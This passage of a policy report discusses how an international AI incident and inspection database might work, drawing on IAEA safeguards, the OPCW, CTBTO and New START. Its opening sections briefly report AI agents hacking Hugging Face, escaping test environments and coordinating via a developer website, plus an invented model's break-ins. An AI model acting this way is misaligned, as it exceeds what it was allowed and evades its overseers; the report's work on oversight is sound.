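The European Commission learned more than California did, at least informally. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before they became public. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion by then, so OpenAI presumably told the Commission about its own role before that role became public.

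The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. By mid-October the EU was investigating both companies. The case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

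Informal contact also leaves no reliable record. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported a separate incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. One regulator might be able to act on a phone call, but another country would need a dated entry.

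A record of the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach would need to state the investigation's limits. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Without these details, a reader might conclude that the investigators had found no fault with OpenAI's response.

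*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes would address the gaps that kept the breach below California's threshold. Neither California nor the EU required an independent investigation of the breach, and GovAI recommends one for every sufficiently serious incident or near miss.

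Its remaining proposals are more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on which data developers must preserve, trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and checks that developers fix failures and share the lessons. For a database, the rules on preserving data may matter most, because nobody can correct an entry if the developer has deleted the logs behind it.

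### Finding what nobody reported

Staff could look for gaps by comparing declarations with findings and open sources, much as nuclear inspectors compare information from different sources. Another case from 2026 shows what this might uncover. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German website for developers as a noticeboard. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report but did not say when. If a database held the dates of the report and of the researchers' discovery, readers could see which came first.

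The secretariat should first ask the developer about a mismatch, because agents can give a false name and a news article can be wrong. It could record the question, the deadline and the answer, and ask for an inspection if the answer did not explain the mismatch.

The database should record refused requests in the same way. Corvane refused to share logs showing how its own staff use the model, and it may have had a good reason. That reason would look weaker if Corvane refused at three inspections while other developers supplied their logs. The database should also record inspections that end early, with the results up to that point. Otherwise a developer could keep bad results out of the database by ending the visit.

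The European Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete or misleading answer as well as for a refusal, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. In a voluntary scheme, the only penalty may be a database entry that other governments can read.

Only employees can see some gaps. SB 53 makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic risk, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but those reports go to the employer. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticises lawmakers for weakening the protections before the law passed. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In August, a state legislator said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and there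 was no auditor who could check.

An international database would need a way for people to send tips without going through their employer. The secretariat could store names separately from the tips and remove details that only a few people know, since a precise account from a team of ten can reveal who wrote it. Because a rival could also send in false accusations, a tip should lead to questions or an inspection, and only what the inspectors confirm should become a finding.

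### Blame and under-reporting

Many of these measures could make developers less willing to report. Wei and Heim write that companies and individuals commonly cite fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Firms that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer documents, which would leave inspectors with less to examine.

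Supporters of confidential channels reply that people will report more if the recipient cannot punish them. In American aviation, an agency with no power over airlines receives the reports and removes the names. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) similarly suggests protecting AI developers from liability that arises from taking part, with sanctions for deliberate or negligent misreporting. The Commission has taken a smaller step by stating on its reporting form that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

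Confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will report. When American railways copied the aviation scheme, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the scheme would suit AI, where developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Compulsory reporting can work despite the threat of blame. Wei and Heim cite a study in which complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average after states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general.

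It would make sense to use both compulsory entries for inspections and serious incidents and a confidential channel for near misses. Wei and Heim found that systems which combine learning with accountability are rare, so a separate body with no power to punish should probably run the confidential channel. The channel's protection should cover the report but not the event itself. Otherwise Corvane could report the splitting trick in confidence the evening before an inspection, and the inspectors would have to leave it out of the record.

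## The nuclear precedent: what the IAEA collects and who sees it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs both compulsory checks and voluntary reporting. Almost everything its inspectors find under nuclear safeguards stays inside the agency, but every participating state can read the reports that states choose to make about smuggled material or reactor faults.

### Three streams of information

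Nuclear safeguards begin with a state's own accounts. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges it to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its nuclear material. The state reports to the IAEA how much material each plant holds, receives and ships, and describes the plant's design. An older set of rules from 1968, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), also requires inventories to list the material's composition, physical form and location.

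Many states have also signed an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement introduced in 1997 that requires them to describe their uranium mines, nuclear waste, relevant research, exports of sensitive equipment and every building on a nuclear site. According to the IAEA, most of the information it uses comes from states' declarations.

The second stream comes from the agency's own work. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports and then check that the material is there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because tiny traces can reveal an activity that the state never declared. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. In 2023 it had 26,000 seals in place, maintained 1,376 cameras and monitored 165 facilities remotely.

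The third stream consists of open sources and tips. Analysts study satellite images, scientific papers, trade data and company publications. A government or organisation can also volunteer information about another state. The agency says such tips are a very small part of its information, and it compares them with its other evidence.

The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field in 2024, at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2023 it carried out 3,136 checks at 1,367 sites. Only some of these were inspections in the agency's narrow sense. IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) lists 2,195 inspections, 633 checks of a plant's design and 183 visits under additional protocols, or 3,011 checks in all. An AI database would have to define "inspection" just as carefully, because the 2018 total is 37% higher than the number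 of inspections alone.

Between 2018 and 2023, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards rose by about 11%, while the number of checks rose by about 4%.

### What a nuclear finding looks like

An invented plutonium plant can show how the accounts work. It starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, so 600 kg should remain. Inspectors measure 560 kg. The difference is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

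MUF = (starting stock + receipts − shipments) − measured stock = 600 − 560 = 40 kg

The IAEA calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity" because it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive from that much. The missing 40 kg is five times that amount. But if the plant's measurement errors add up to about 1% of the plutonium it handles in a year, or 80 kg, they could explain the whole gap.

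The model agreement for NPT states therefore requires the agency to give the MUF, with its limits of accuracy, for each area of a plant. The agreement calls this statement a "technical conclusion". In an AI record, it would count as a finding, like Corvane 4's 12 break-ins out of 40.

### From evidence to a yearly conclusion

For each state, a team of agency staff called a state evaluation group checks whether the state's declarations are consistent with one another, with what inspectors measured and with everything else the agency knows. If a satellite image showed a building that the state should have declared, the agency would ask about it and might request a visit.

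The group also decides where to look hardest. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how it does so:

1. The group works out every plausible route by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting plutonium from a declared plant or building a secret one.
2. It estimates how long each route would take: up to two years, two to five years, or longer.
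3. It sets a target for detecting each step. Short routes, and those involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium, get more frequent and intensive checks.
4. It chooses the checks that would meet those targets, and an annual plan schedules them.

Different groups could easily reach different estimates from the same facts. To prevent this, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret plant with standard processing times. The agency began the project in 2019, finalised the procedure in 2024 and had applied it to 45 states by mid-2025.

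Before the agency draws a conclusion about a state, it must have carried out enough checks and dealt with the anomalies they raised. Committees review the evaluation reports, and separate teams re-examine a selection each year. The wording of the conclusion depends on the agreement that the state has signed. For 2024 the results were:

| Agreement | States | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
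| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation still under way | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement for specific items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer (China, France, Russia, the UK, the US) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as the agreement allows |
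| Outdated protocol for states with little nuclear material | 15 | None |

The distinction between "all" and "declared" owes much to the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had been trying to develop nuclear weapons and had hidden part of the effort inside its declared nuclear programme. The agency's checks had worked well on declared material but were poor at detecting anything else. The agency began to use environmental samples and satellite images, and the additional protocol gave inspectors access to more places. In 1999 the agency concluded for the first time that all of a state's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

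For the 61 states in the second row, the agency had not finished looking for undeclared activities, so the word "declared" does not imply suspicion. The 15 states without a conclusion had old protocols that suspend the agency's right to an initial inventory and to verify in the country. An AI database would need similar wording to distinguish a developer that inspectors had cleared from one they had only partly examined.

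The results for 2025 have a more serious gap. According to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency could not draw a conclusion about material Iran had previously declared at several facilities, or verify Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran wrote in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", as the IAEA (2026) reported to its Board.

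Inspectors also could not reach some of Ukraine's nuclear material because of the war. But Ukraine cooperated, and the agency still drew a conclusion about the country, though not the broader one about all its material. If a database recorded only "not verified", readers could not tell these cases apart.

Comparing all the evidence can also fail to settle a question for decades. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared material. It could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards.

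### Who sees the results

The agency gives most readers conclusions and keeps most of the evidence.

| Reader | What this reader sees |
|---|---|
| State evaluation group and other authorised staff | Declarations, measurements, images and tips, as far as their duties require |
| The state concerned | Its own declarations, and the agency's questions and statements to it |
| Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states | Conclusions, and specific information about a state where the agency needs to provide it |
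| Other member states | In practice, reports written for the Board |
| The public | The yearly statement of conclusions and its background, if the Board agrees to release them |

The Board's main yearly document is the Safeguards Implementation Report. The 2018 edition is marked "Restricted Distribution" and "For official use only". It opens with a statement of the conclusions, then a background section that explains them and gives worldwide totals. The Director General asked the Board to release these two parts. The restricted remainder includes data on the checks in each state, estimated costs by state and a chapter on difficulties, such as weaknesses in national accounting systems. A reader of the public parts can therefore learn that a neighbouring state received a favourable conclusion, but not how much checking supports it.

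The Board must authorise publication each year. At the Board's June 2026 meeting, Australia asked it to release the statement and background for 2025 (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026).

Outsiders have also published restricted documents. The website Arms Control Law hosts a copy of the restricted 2018 report. Iran Watch, which follows Iran's weapons programmes, has a copy of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that still carries the marking "For official use only". The Board can later release a report, so the marking alone does not prove a leak. But in June 2026 Reuters saw a still-confidential report on Iran that the agency had sent to member states, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

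Any document from an AI database that went to dozens of governments would probably leak too. The IAEA limits the damage by withholding most plant designs, camera images and sample data from its Board of Governors, so a leaked report can embarrass a state without showing a competitor how to build its enrichment plant. Iran has accused the agency of leaking more sensitive information than these reports contain.

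### The confidentiality rules

The confidentiality rules differ slightly between the three main texts. Paragraph 13 of INFCIRC/66, the 1968 document on which the agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan are based, requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Staff may share confidential information only with the Director General and with colleagues he has authorised to receive it because they need it for their safeguards work.

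Paragraph 14 forbids the agency to publish safeguards information or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with three exceptions:

- The Board and staff who need specific information may receive it, but only as far as the agency's safeguards duties require.
- The agency may publish summarised lists of the items under safeguards if the Board decides so.
- It may publish anything further only if the Board decides so and every state directly concerned agrees.

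Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive agreements, has stricter rules on publication than INFCIRC/66. Publishing even summarised information about a state's nuclear material requires both a Board decision and the consent of the states directly concerned. A state with a comprehensive agreement can therefore block publication of a list that INFCIRC/66 would let the Board publish over the state's objection.

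All these paragraphs restrict the agency and its staff. They do not require the governments that read Board documents to keep them secret, which may help explain how journalists get copies. A treaty for an AI database could require secrecy from its members as well, although it would be difficult to find the source of a leak among dozens of governments.

Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information. The regime must include general principles for handling this information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically, so member states have some control over the rules without seeing the secrets. Under Article 7, a state can also ask for "managed access",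 in which it agrees arrangements with inspectors to keep sensitive details out of their view.

Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 may be the most useful rule for AI. The IAEA must ask for no more information than it needs, and a state can have the agency examine especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises. The documents can stay in the country as long as inspectors can easily return to them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the same approach to training code and data. The disadvantage is that a later investigator would depend on the developer's continued cooperation, as the agency now depends on Iran's.

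The agency's technical measures have to protect information on its way to Vienna and after it arrives. States can send declarations through a secure website, the State Declarations Portal, which has several layers of security and logs each exchange. By the end of June 2025, 127 states, the European Commission and the Brazilian-Argentine nuclear inspectorate had joined. The safeguards department has introduced a chatbot that runs offline on its own computers, so that staff can use a language model without sending confidential text to an outside company. The staff of an AI inspection database would need a similar arrangement, because the company providing the language model might itself be under inspection.

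### Two voluntary databases

The agency's Incident and Trafficking Database has different readers. It covers nuclear and other radioactive material that has escaped official control, for example through theft, loss, smuggling or illegal dumping. More than 140 states take part, and they have reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. Each state appoints a contact person and decides what to report. The agency passes the reports to the other participating states and to some international organisations. The public gets yearly totals and a general description of trends.

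A second database, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, covers mishaps at nuclear power plants. The IAEA runs it with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. A coordinator in each participating country, usually from the nuclear regulator, selects events that others could learn from. The reports describe what happened, why, and what the plant changed. Regulators and other approved users in the participating countries can read them, and the two agencies periodically publish summaries of the lessons.

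| | Nuclear safeguards | Incident and Trafficking Database | Operating-experience system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Check that states keep their commitments | Help states find missing material and spot patterns | Prevent the same fault at another plant |
| Contributors | States, which must report, and the agency's inspectors | States that choose to report | National coordinators in participating countries |
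| Main readers | Authorised agency staff | Participating states and some international organisations | Regulators and other approved users in participating countries |
| What the public gets | Conclusions and totals | Totals and trends | Summaries of lessons |

The reason for the difference is practical. If a thief takes a radioactive source, the neighbouring country needs to know before the source reaches the border, so the IAEA has to share the report. If a valve fails in one reactor, engineers at similar reactors need the technical details. By contrast, mainly the people who check a fuel plant's inventory have a legitimate use for it, and it could also help a thief.

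Corvane could produce all three kinds of information. The findings from its inspection would resemble nuclear safeguards data. If someone stole the weights of Corvane 4, other governments would need a warning like those in the trafficking database. The splitting trick would belong in a database like the operating-experience system.

Both voluntary databases contain incident reports, which the IAEA's safeguards inspectors have not necessarily checked. A state that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may not have disclosed them. A rise in reports from one year to the next may reflect more theft or better reporting. The trafficking database is therefore more useful for alerting states to particular cases than for ranking states, and the same would be true of a voluntary AI database.

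### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The same year Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued that the nuclear governance model would not work for AI. Later proposals for AI registries and inspections borrow heavily from nuclear safeguards, so Afina and Lewis's objections are directly relevant to what a database could hold.

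The most common objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI capability is harder to measure than nuclear material. A kilogram of plutonium is the same in Japan and Brazil, and inspectors from any country can weigh it. AI capability has no such unit, and a score depends heavily on the test conditions, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Supporters of the comparison can reply that nuclear inspectors measure an essential ingredient of nuclear weapons rather than how dangerous a country is, and that AI inspectors could likewise count advanced chips. Nuclear measurement is also less exact than the objection suggests. The hypothetical plutonium plant could lose enough plutonium for several bombs within its margin of error, so the agency supplements its accounting with seals and cameras.

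The reply works for the chips, but much less well for what people do with them. Plutonium that enters a plant must still be somewhere, so an inspector who arrives six months late can measure what remains. An hour of computing leaves only logs, which the operator can delete or falsify. Continuous monitoring, like that done by the agency's cameras, would be more important for AI than periodic visits.

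Model weights are harder still to account for. When someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the plant has 8 kg less, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and its fingerprint still matches the one in the database. Inspectors could look for signs of copying in security and access logs, but they could not detect it by taking inventory, as they can with stolen plutonium.

The agency has some experience of judging capability. When it estimates how quickly a state could obtain material for a bomb, it considers the state's industry, equipment and knowledge, which it cannot weigh as it can nuclear material. Its model plant and standard times show that inspectors can make such judgements more consistent. But the agency uses these estimates mainly to decide where to look. A country's technical ability does not breach its agreement, whereas Corvane 4 failed the invented AI limit because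 of what it could do. A capability estimate used to decide compliance needs a stronger basis than one used to help plan inspections.

Critics can also point out that a secret AI project may be harder to find than a secret nuclear one. Uranium work leaves particles that a laboratory can identify in a dust sample, but a forbidden training run in an ordinary data centre leaves no comparable trace. The building also looks the same from a satellite whatever its chips are doing. Large data centres are still difficult to hide, because they need land, electricity and cooling. Open sources would therefore help more with finding undeclared sites than with finding undeclared work at declared ones. Iraq hid nuclear work at both kinds of site.

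Speed is another difference. The agency draws its conclusions once a year and considers a route to bomb material short if it would take two years or less. An AI developer can change a model several times in that period. The yearly cycle might suit conclusions about a developer's security practices or chips, but not about a particular model.

The lighter treatment of nuclear-weapon states may be the hardest part of the precedent to defend. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT offer some or all of their civilian activities, and the agency checks selected facilities among them. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, are both in this group. If an AI agreement copied the arrangement, the database would hold detailed records on countries with few frontier models,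 but for the United States and China it would cover only what they had offered for inspection. An AI treaty could use the agency's accounting methods and secrecy rules without copying its membership terms, but both governments would still have to accept inspections at home that neither has to accept for its nuclear weapons.

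## Chemical weapons, nuclear tests and arms reduction treaties

The New START treaty limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026. It allowed Russian inspectors to count US warheads. The two governments also exchanged data about their forces and kept most of it from everyone else. Two international organizations share verification data more widely. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends each member state the other members' declarations, but keeps most of what its inspectors see inside factories confidential. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) gives its members all the data from its monitoring stations.

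| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Declarations by member states, inspections by OPCW staff | Monitoring stations around the world | Declarations by each side, inspections by the other |
| Who can read the detailed evidence | The inspected state and the OPCW staff who need it | Every member state | The two governments |
| What the public gets | General information, and details about a state only if it agrees | Announcements of major events | Totals, and whatever each side publishes about itself |

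### The OPCW's confidentiality rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses. A company that opens its plant to inspectors may fear that they will learn how its process works, or that a competitor's government will read about it in a report. The treaty's main protections are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Under this annex, information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the OPCW's Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the treaty.

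The detailed policy of the OPCW (2017) divides confidential information into three levels:

| Level | Possible effect of a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm to the interests of a state or company, or to the treaty | General reports on the results of verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, inspection plans, unpublished information about production processes |
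| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples and their analysis, site plans, process diagrams, customer lists with the amounts sold |

A declaration can have any of the three confidentiality levels, because each state chooses the level for the information it supplies. The OPCW cannot change that level without the state's written consent, and the protection has no time limit unless the state sets one.

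The classification level determines how carefully people must handle a document, but not who may read it. Even if a state marks its annual declaration Highly Protected, every other member still receives a copy. If the level restricted access, a state could avoid scrutiny by choosing the highest level for everything. For most other information, access depends on whether a person needs it for a specific task, and seniority alone is not enough.

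Members routinely receive one another's initial and annual declarations, general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification, and anything else that the Convention requires the OPCW to send to all of them. The annex's list does not include individual inspection reports. Staff must put any sensitive details in a report into a less sensitive form before sending it to anyone besides the secretariat and the inspected state. A government can therefore read what a foreign state declared about its chemical industry without seeing everything that inspectors found at a particular plant.

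Governments that receive this information must also protect it, a duty missing from the IAEA confidentiality rules described earlier. Each government must handle OPCW information according to its confidentiality level and, if asked, explain how it does so. The policy suggests protecting the information at least as well as comparable national secrets. The duty to protect it gives the Director-General a legal basis for investigating a leak from a government.

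The secretariat's staff work under tighter controls. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about it. Staff store files on a plant under a code instead of its name, as far as effective verification allows, and a log records who opened each file and when. Staff need the consent of a second, senior person to copy a Highly Protected document, and each copy is numbered. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the annex's ban on disclosure has no end date.

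### Managed access to a plant

These controls matter less if sensitive information never leaves the factory. Like the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the Convention allows managed access, which lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see as long as it still shows that it complies with the treaty. The state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, and the inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them.

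Suppose a pesticide factory uses a secret catalyst. To check whether anyone is diverting chemicals to weapons, inspectors may need to see the storage tanks, the stock records and a diagram of the process, but they do not need the recipe for the catalyst. An agreement between the OPCW and the state can settle beforehand which areas the inspectors may enter, how they take samples, and which records and instruments they may use. The inspectors read the process diagram on the premises and the company then locks it away again, so the OPCW has no copy to lose.

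Inspectors can also carry away information by accident, for example as dust on their clothes. The policy therefore allows for changing clothes, cleaning instruments and, if nothing else works, leaving equipment behind. The state receives copies of the material inspectors collect. Inspectors need the state's consent to remove anything from the site that it considers confidential and has not received a copy of.

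The state has less control over the findings. If the inspectors still consider a fact relevant to compliance after full consultation, the state cannot keep it out of the preliminary findings. The final report must contain only facts that bear on compliance, and inspectors may not record unrelated information they come across by chance. This protects the catalyst, but a later investigator with a different question may find nothing relevant in the file. The treaty's drafters had to decide in advance what counted as relevant, and AI inspectors would need an equally precise mandate.

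There is less time to prepare for a challenge inspection, which can start within 12 hours of notification (Wasil, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, 2024). The team then has to negotiate some of the limits on access with the state. If the state refuses access, inspectors may not be able to tell whether it is protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation. The treaty therefore requires the state to demonstrate compliance, whatever it chooses to keep from the inspectors.

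### Disputes about a leak

The OPCW treats any unauthorised disclosure as a breach, whether or not it was deliberate or did harm. If a state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. If the investigation takes longer than three months, he should send an interim report to the states concerned. He can discipline current staff and take financial benefits away from former staff. In serious cases he can also lift their legal immunity, so that a national court can try them.

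A state dissatisfied with the result can take the matter to the Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality. The commission has 20 members, four from each of five world regions. States nominate them for their expertise in fields such as law, data security or the chemical industry, and they serve in a personal capacity. The commission tries mediation first, normally through five members, one from each region. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states in dispute with each other can agree beforehand to accept a binding decision.

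The commission is a standing body. It held its twenty-sixth annual meeting in May 2024, according to *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024).

Companies are important to the system but have a weak position in it. The rules let states bring allegations and disputes, so the pesticide manufacturer would have to persuade its government to act. The annex also exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff, so the company could not claim its losses from the organisation even if an employee sold the recipe. AI developers would probably object to such terms, because the theft of one set of model weights could cause far greater losses than the theft of most chemical recipes.

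### Nuclear tests: raw data for every member

The treaty that bans nuclear test explosions has not entered into force, because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, monitors for explosions anyway. Its planned network has 337 facilities, about 90% of which are in place, according to *About the Treaty* by NORSAR, a Norwegian research institute that takes part in the monitoring. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound too low in pitch for people to hear. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

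About five gigabytes of raw data reach the International Data Centre in Vienna every day, according to CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*. A member state can request all of the data, select part of it, or receive bulletins that list the events the centre has identified.

Most governments need processed data, because a seismic recording from one station rarely shows exactly where the waves began. Analysts compare the arrival times at several stations. If the waves travel at 8 km per second and reach one station a minute before another, the source was about 480 km closer to the first. With enough stations, only one location fits all the arrival times. Analysts estimate the magnitude from the size of the waves, corrected for distance. According to the CTBTO, the processing is meant to tell governments whether an event happened, where, how large it was, and whether it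 was natural or man-made.

Each member state, not the centre, makes the final judgement on whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test. The CTBTO stresses that the data "belong to the Member States", each of which has full access. When stations detected an event in North Korea on 3 September 2017, the CTBTO (2017) announced its time to the second, its coordinates and a magnitude of 5.8, but still wrote "If confirmed as a nuclear test". The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, according to NORSAR.

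Belgium is an example of routine national judgement. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*, the country's data centre reviewed 463 measurements of radioactive particles that year to judge whether the detections flagged in Vienna mattered. Most were irrelevant to the treaty, and none of the rest clearly indicated a nuclear explosion. Belgium works with the Netherlands and Luxembourg on the seismic and sound data.

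A government that distrusts the CTBTO can repeat the analysis with its own experts, so a biased or mistaken bulletin would be hard to defend. CTBTO staff are also under less pressure because they do not have to accuse a member of breaking the treaty. Under the IAEA's safeguards, by contrast, most governments have to rely on the agency's conclusion without seeing the evidence.

Equal access does not give every state an equal ability to use the data. In 2022, a quarter of a century after the treaty opened for signature, about 25% of signatories still lacked a secure account, a national data centre or both, according to the CTBTO (2023). The organisation started a programme that year to help them. A state without trained analysts has the right to judge the evidence for itself, but in practice it mostly has to choose which outside analysis to trust.

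Open access suits seismic data because they reveal little that anyone needs to protect. The waves from an explosion cross borders, and a government could record many of them with its own instruments even if the CTBTO withheld its recordings. A bulletin may list a mine blast, but a competitor would learn almost nothing about the mining company from it. Members also have little to gain by tampering with a station on their territory, since its recording would have to match those of stations elsewhere.

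Raw evidence from an AI inspection would usually be more sensitive than seismic data and harder to verify. It might include a working method of attack, a customer's conversations or details of how a developer trains its models. Letting others read it could cause the harm that the inspection was meant to prevent. The evidence would also usually come only from the developer's own computers, so governments would have no records from foreign stations to help them detect a falsified log. Sharing it with every member would expose the company without giving other governments the independent check that makes seismic data convincing.

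### New START: a database for two governments

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (U.S. Department of State, 2010) contains the main text, which provides for a database and for inspections to confirm what is in it. The system was cheaper and simpler than that of the 1991 START treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The two governments exchanged several kinds of information:

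- **Declarations twice a year.** Each side gave its numbers of deployed missiles and bombers, launchers and warheads. As ThePrint describes, these included a breakdown by type of weapon and by base.
- **Notifications of changes.** When a missile entered or left service, for example, its owner told the other side. There were five or six notifications a day on average, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a think tank in Moscow, or about 2,000 a year.
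- **Telemetry.** This is the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The two sides shared it for an equal number of launches, and a joint commission agreed on the details, for instance in the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012).

Inspectors checked the records against the actual weapons. Suppose Russia declared 12 missiles at a base and then reported that one had left for repair. American inspectors who arrived the next day should have found 11. They could compare the missiles' unique identifiers with the database and the number of warheads with the declaration. The notifications kept the records current between visits, so inspectors could check the records without counting every weapon in the country.

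The public saw much less. Either government could publish its own data and the agreed totals for both sides, but publishing anything else from the exchange required the consent of both. The treaty specifically barred them from publishing geographic coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams without that consent. Usually only the US State Department published the totals, although Russia's foreign ministry began to do so near the end of the treaty, according to the Russian International Affairs Council.

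The exchange then broke down in stages. Inspections had stopped by the second half of 2022, when the United States tried to restart them and Russia refused, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. On 21 February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia promised to respect the numerical limits but stopped exchanging data, notifications and telemetry.

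On 28 March 2023 American officials said they would withhold their twice-yearly declaration because Russia had refused to send its own, Fortune (2023) reported. They had offered to continue the exchange. The United States was still sending notifications then, and it later took further countermeasures. By June it had declared Russia's suspension "irresponsible and unlawful", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*.

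New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits informally, but the United States did not reply to the offer and said it wanted a new agreement, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

The Russian International Affairs Council calls the duty to report bomber locations the "final straw" in Moscow's decision. Russia was supposed to give the United States this information while Ukraine was attacking Russian airbases, apparently with help from American intelligence. This is a Russian account, and Moscow also justified the decision by pointing to Western support for Ukraine in general. Still, information that reassures a rival in peacetime can help it choose targets in a war, and this is also true of the addresses of data centres.

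Because only two governments exchanged the data, fewer people could leak it, and each side could respond to non-compliance by withholding its own. But no secretariat collected the declarations or recorded which ones were missing, so neither government had anyone else to turn to when the other stopped. Each was left with old data that became less accurate every month. They can still count missile silos and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile.

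### What 33 treaties show about inspectors

In most two-party treaties the countries inspect each other, as the United States and Russia did under New START, while treaties with many members more often have an institution carry out inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari measured this difference in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026.

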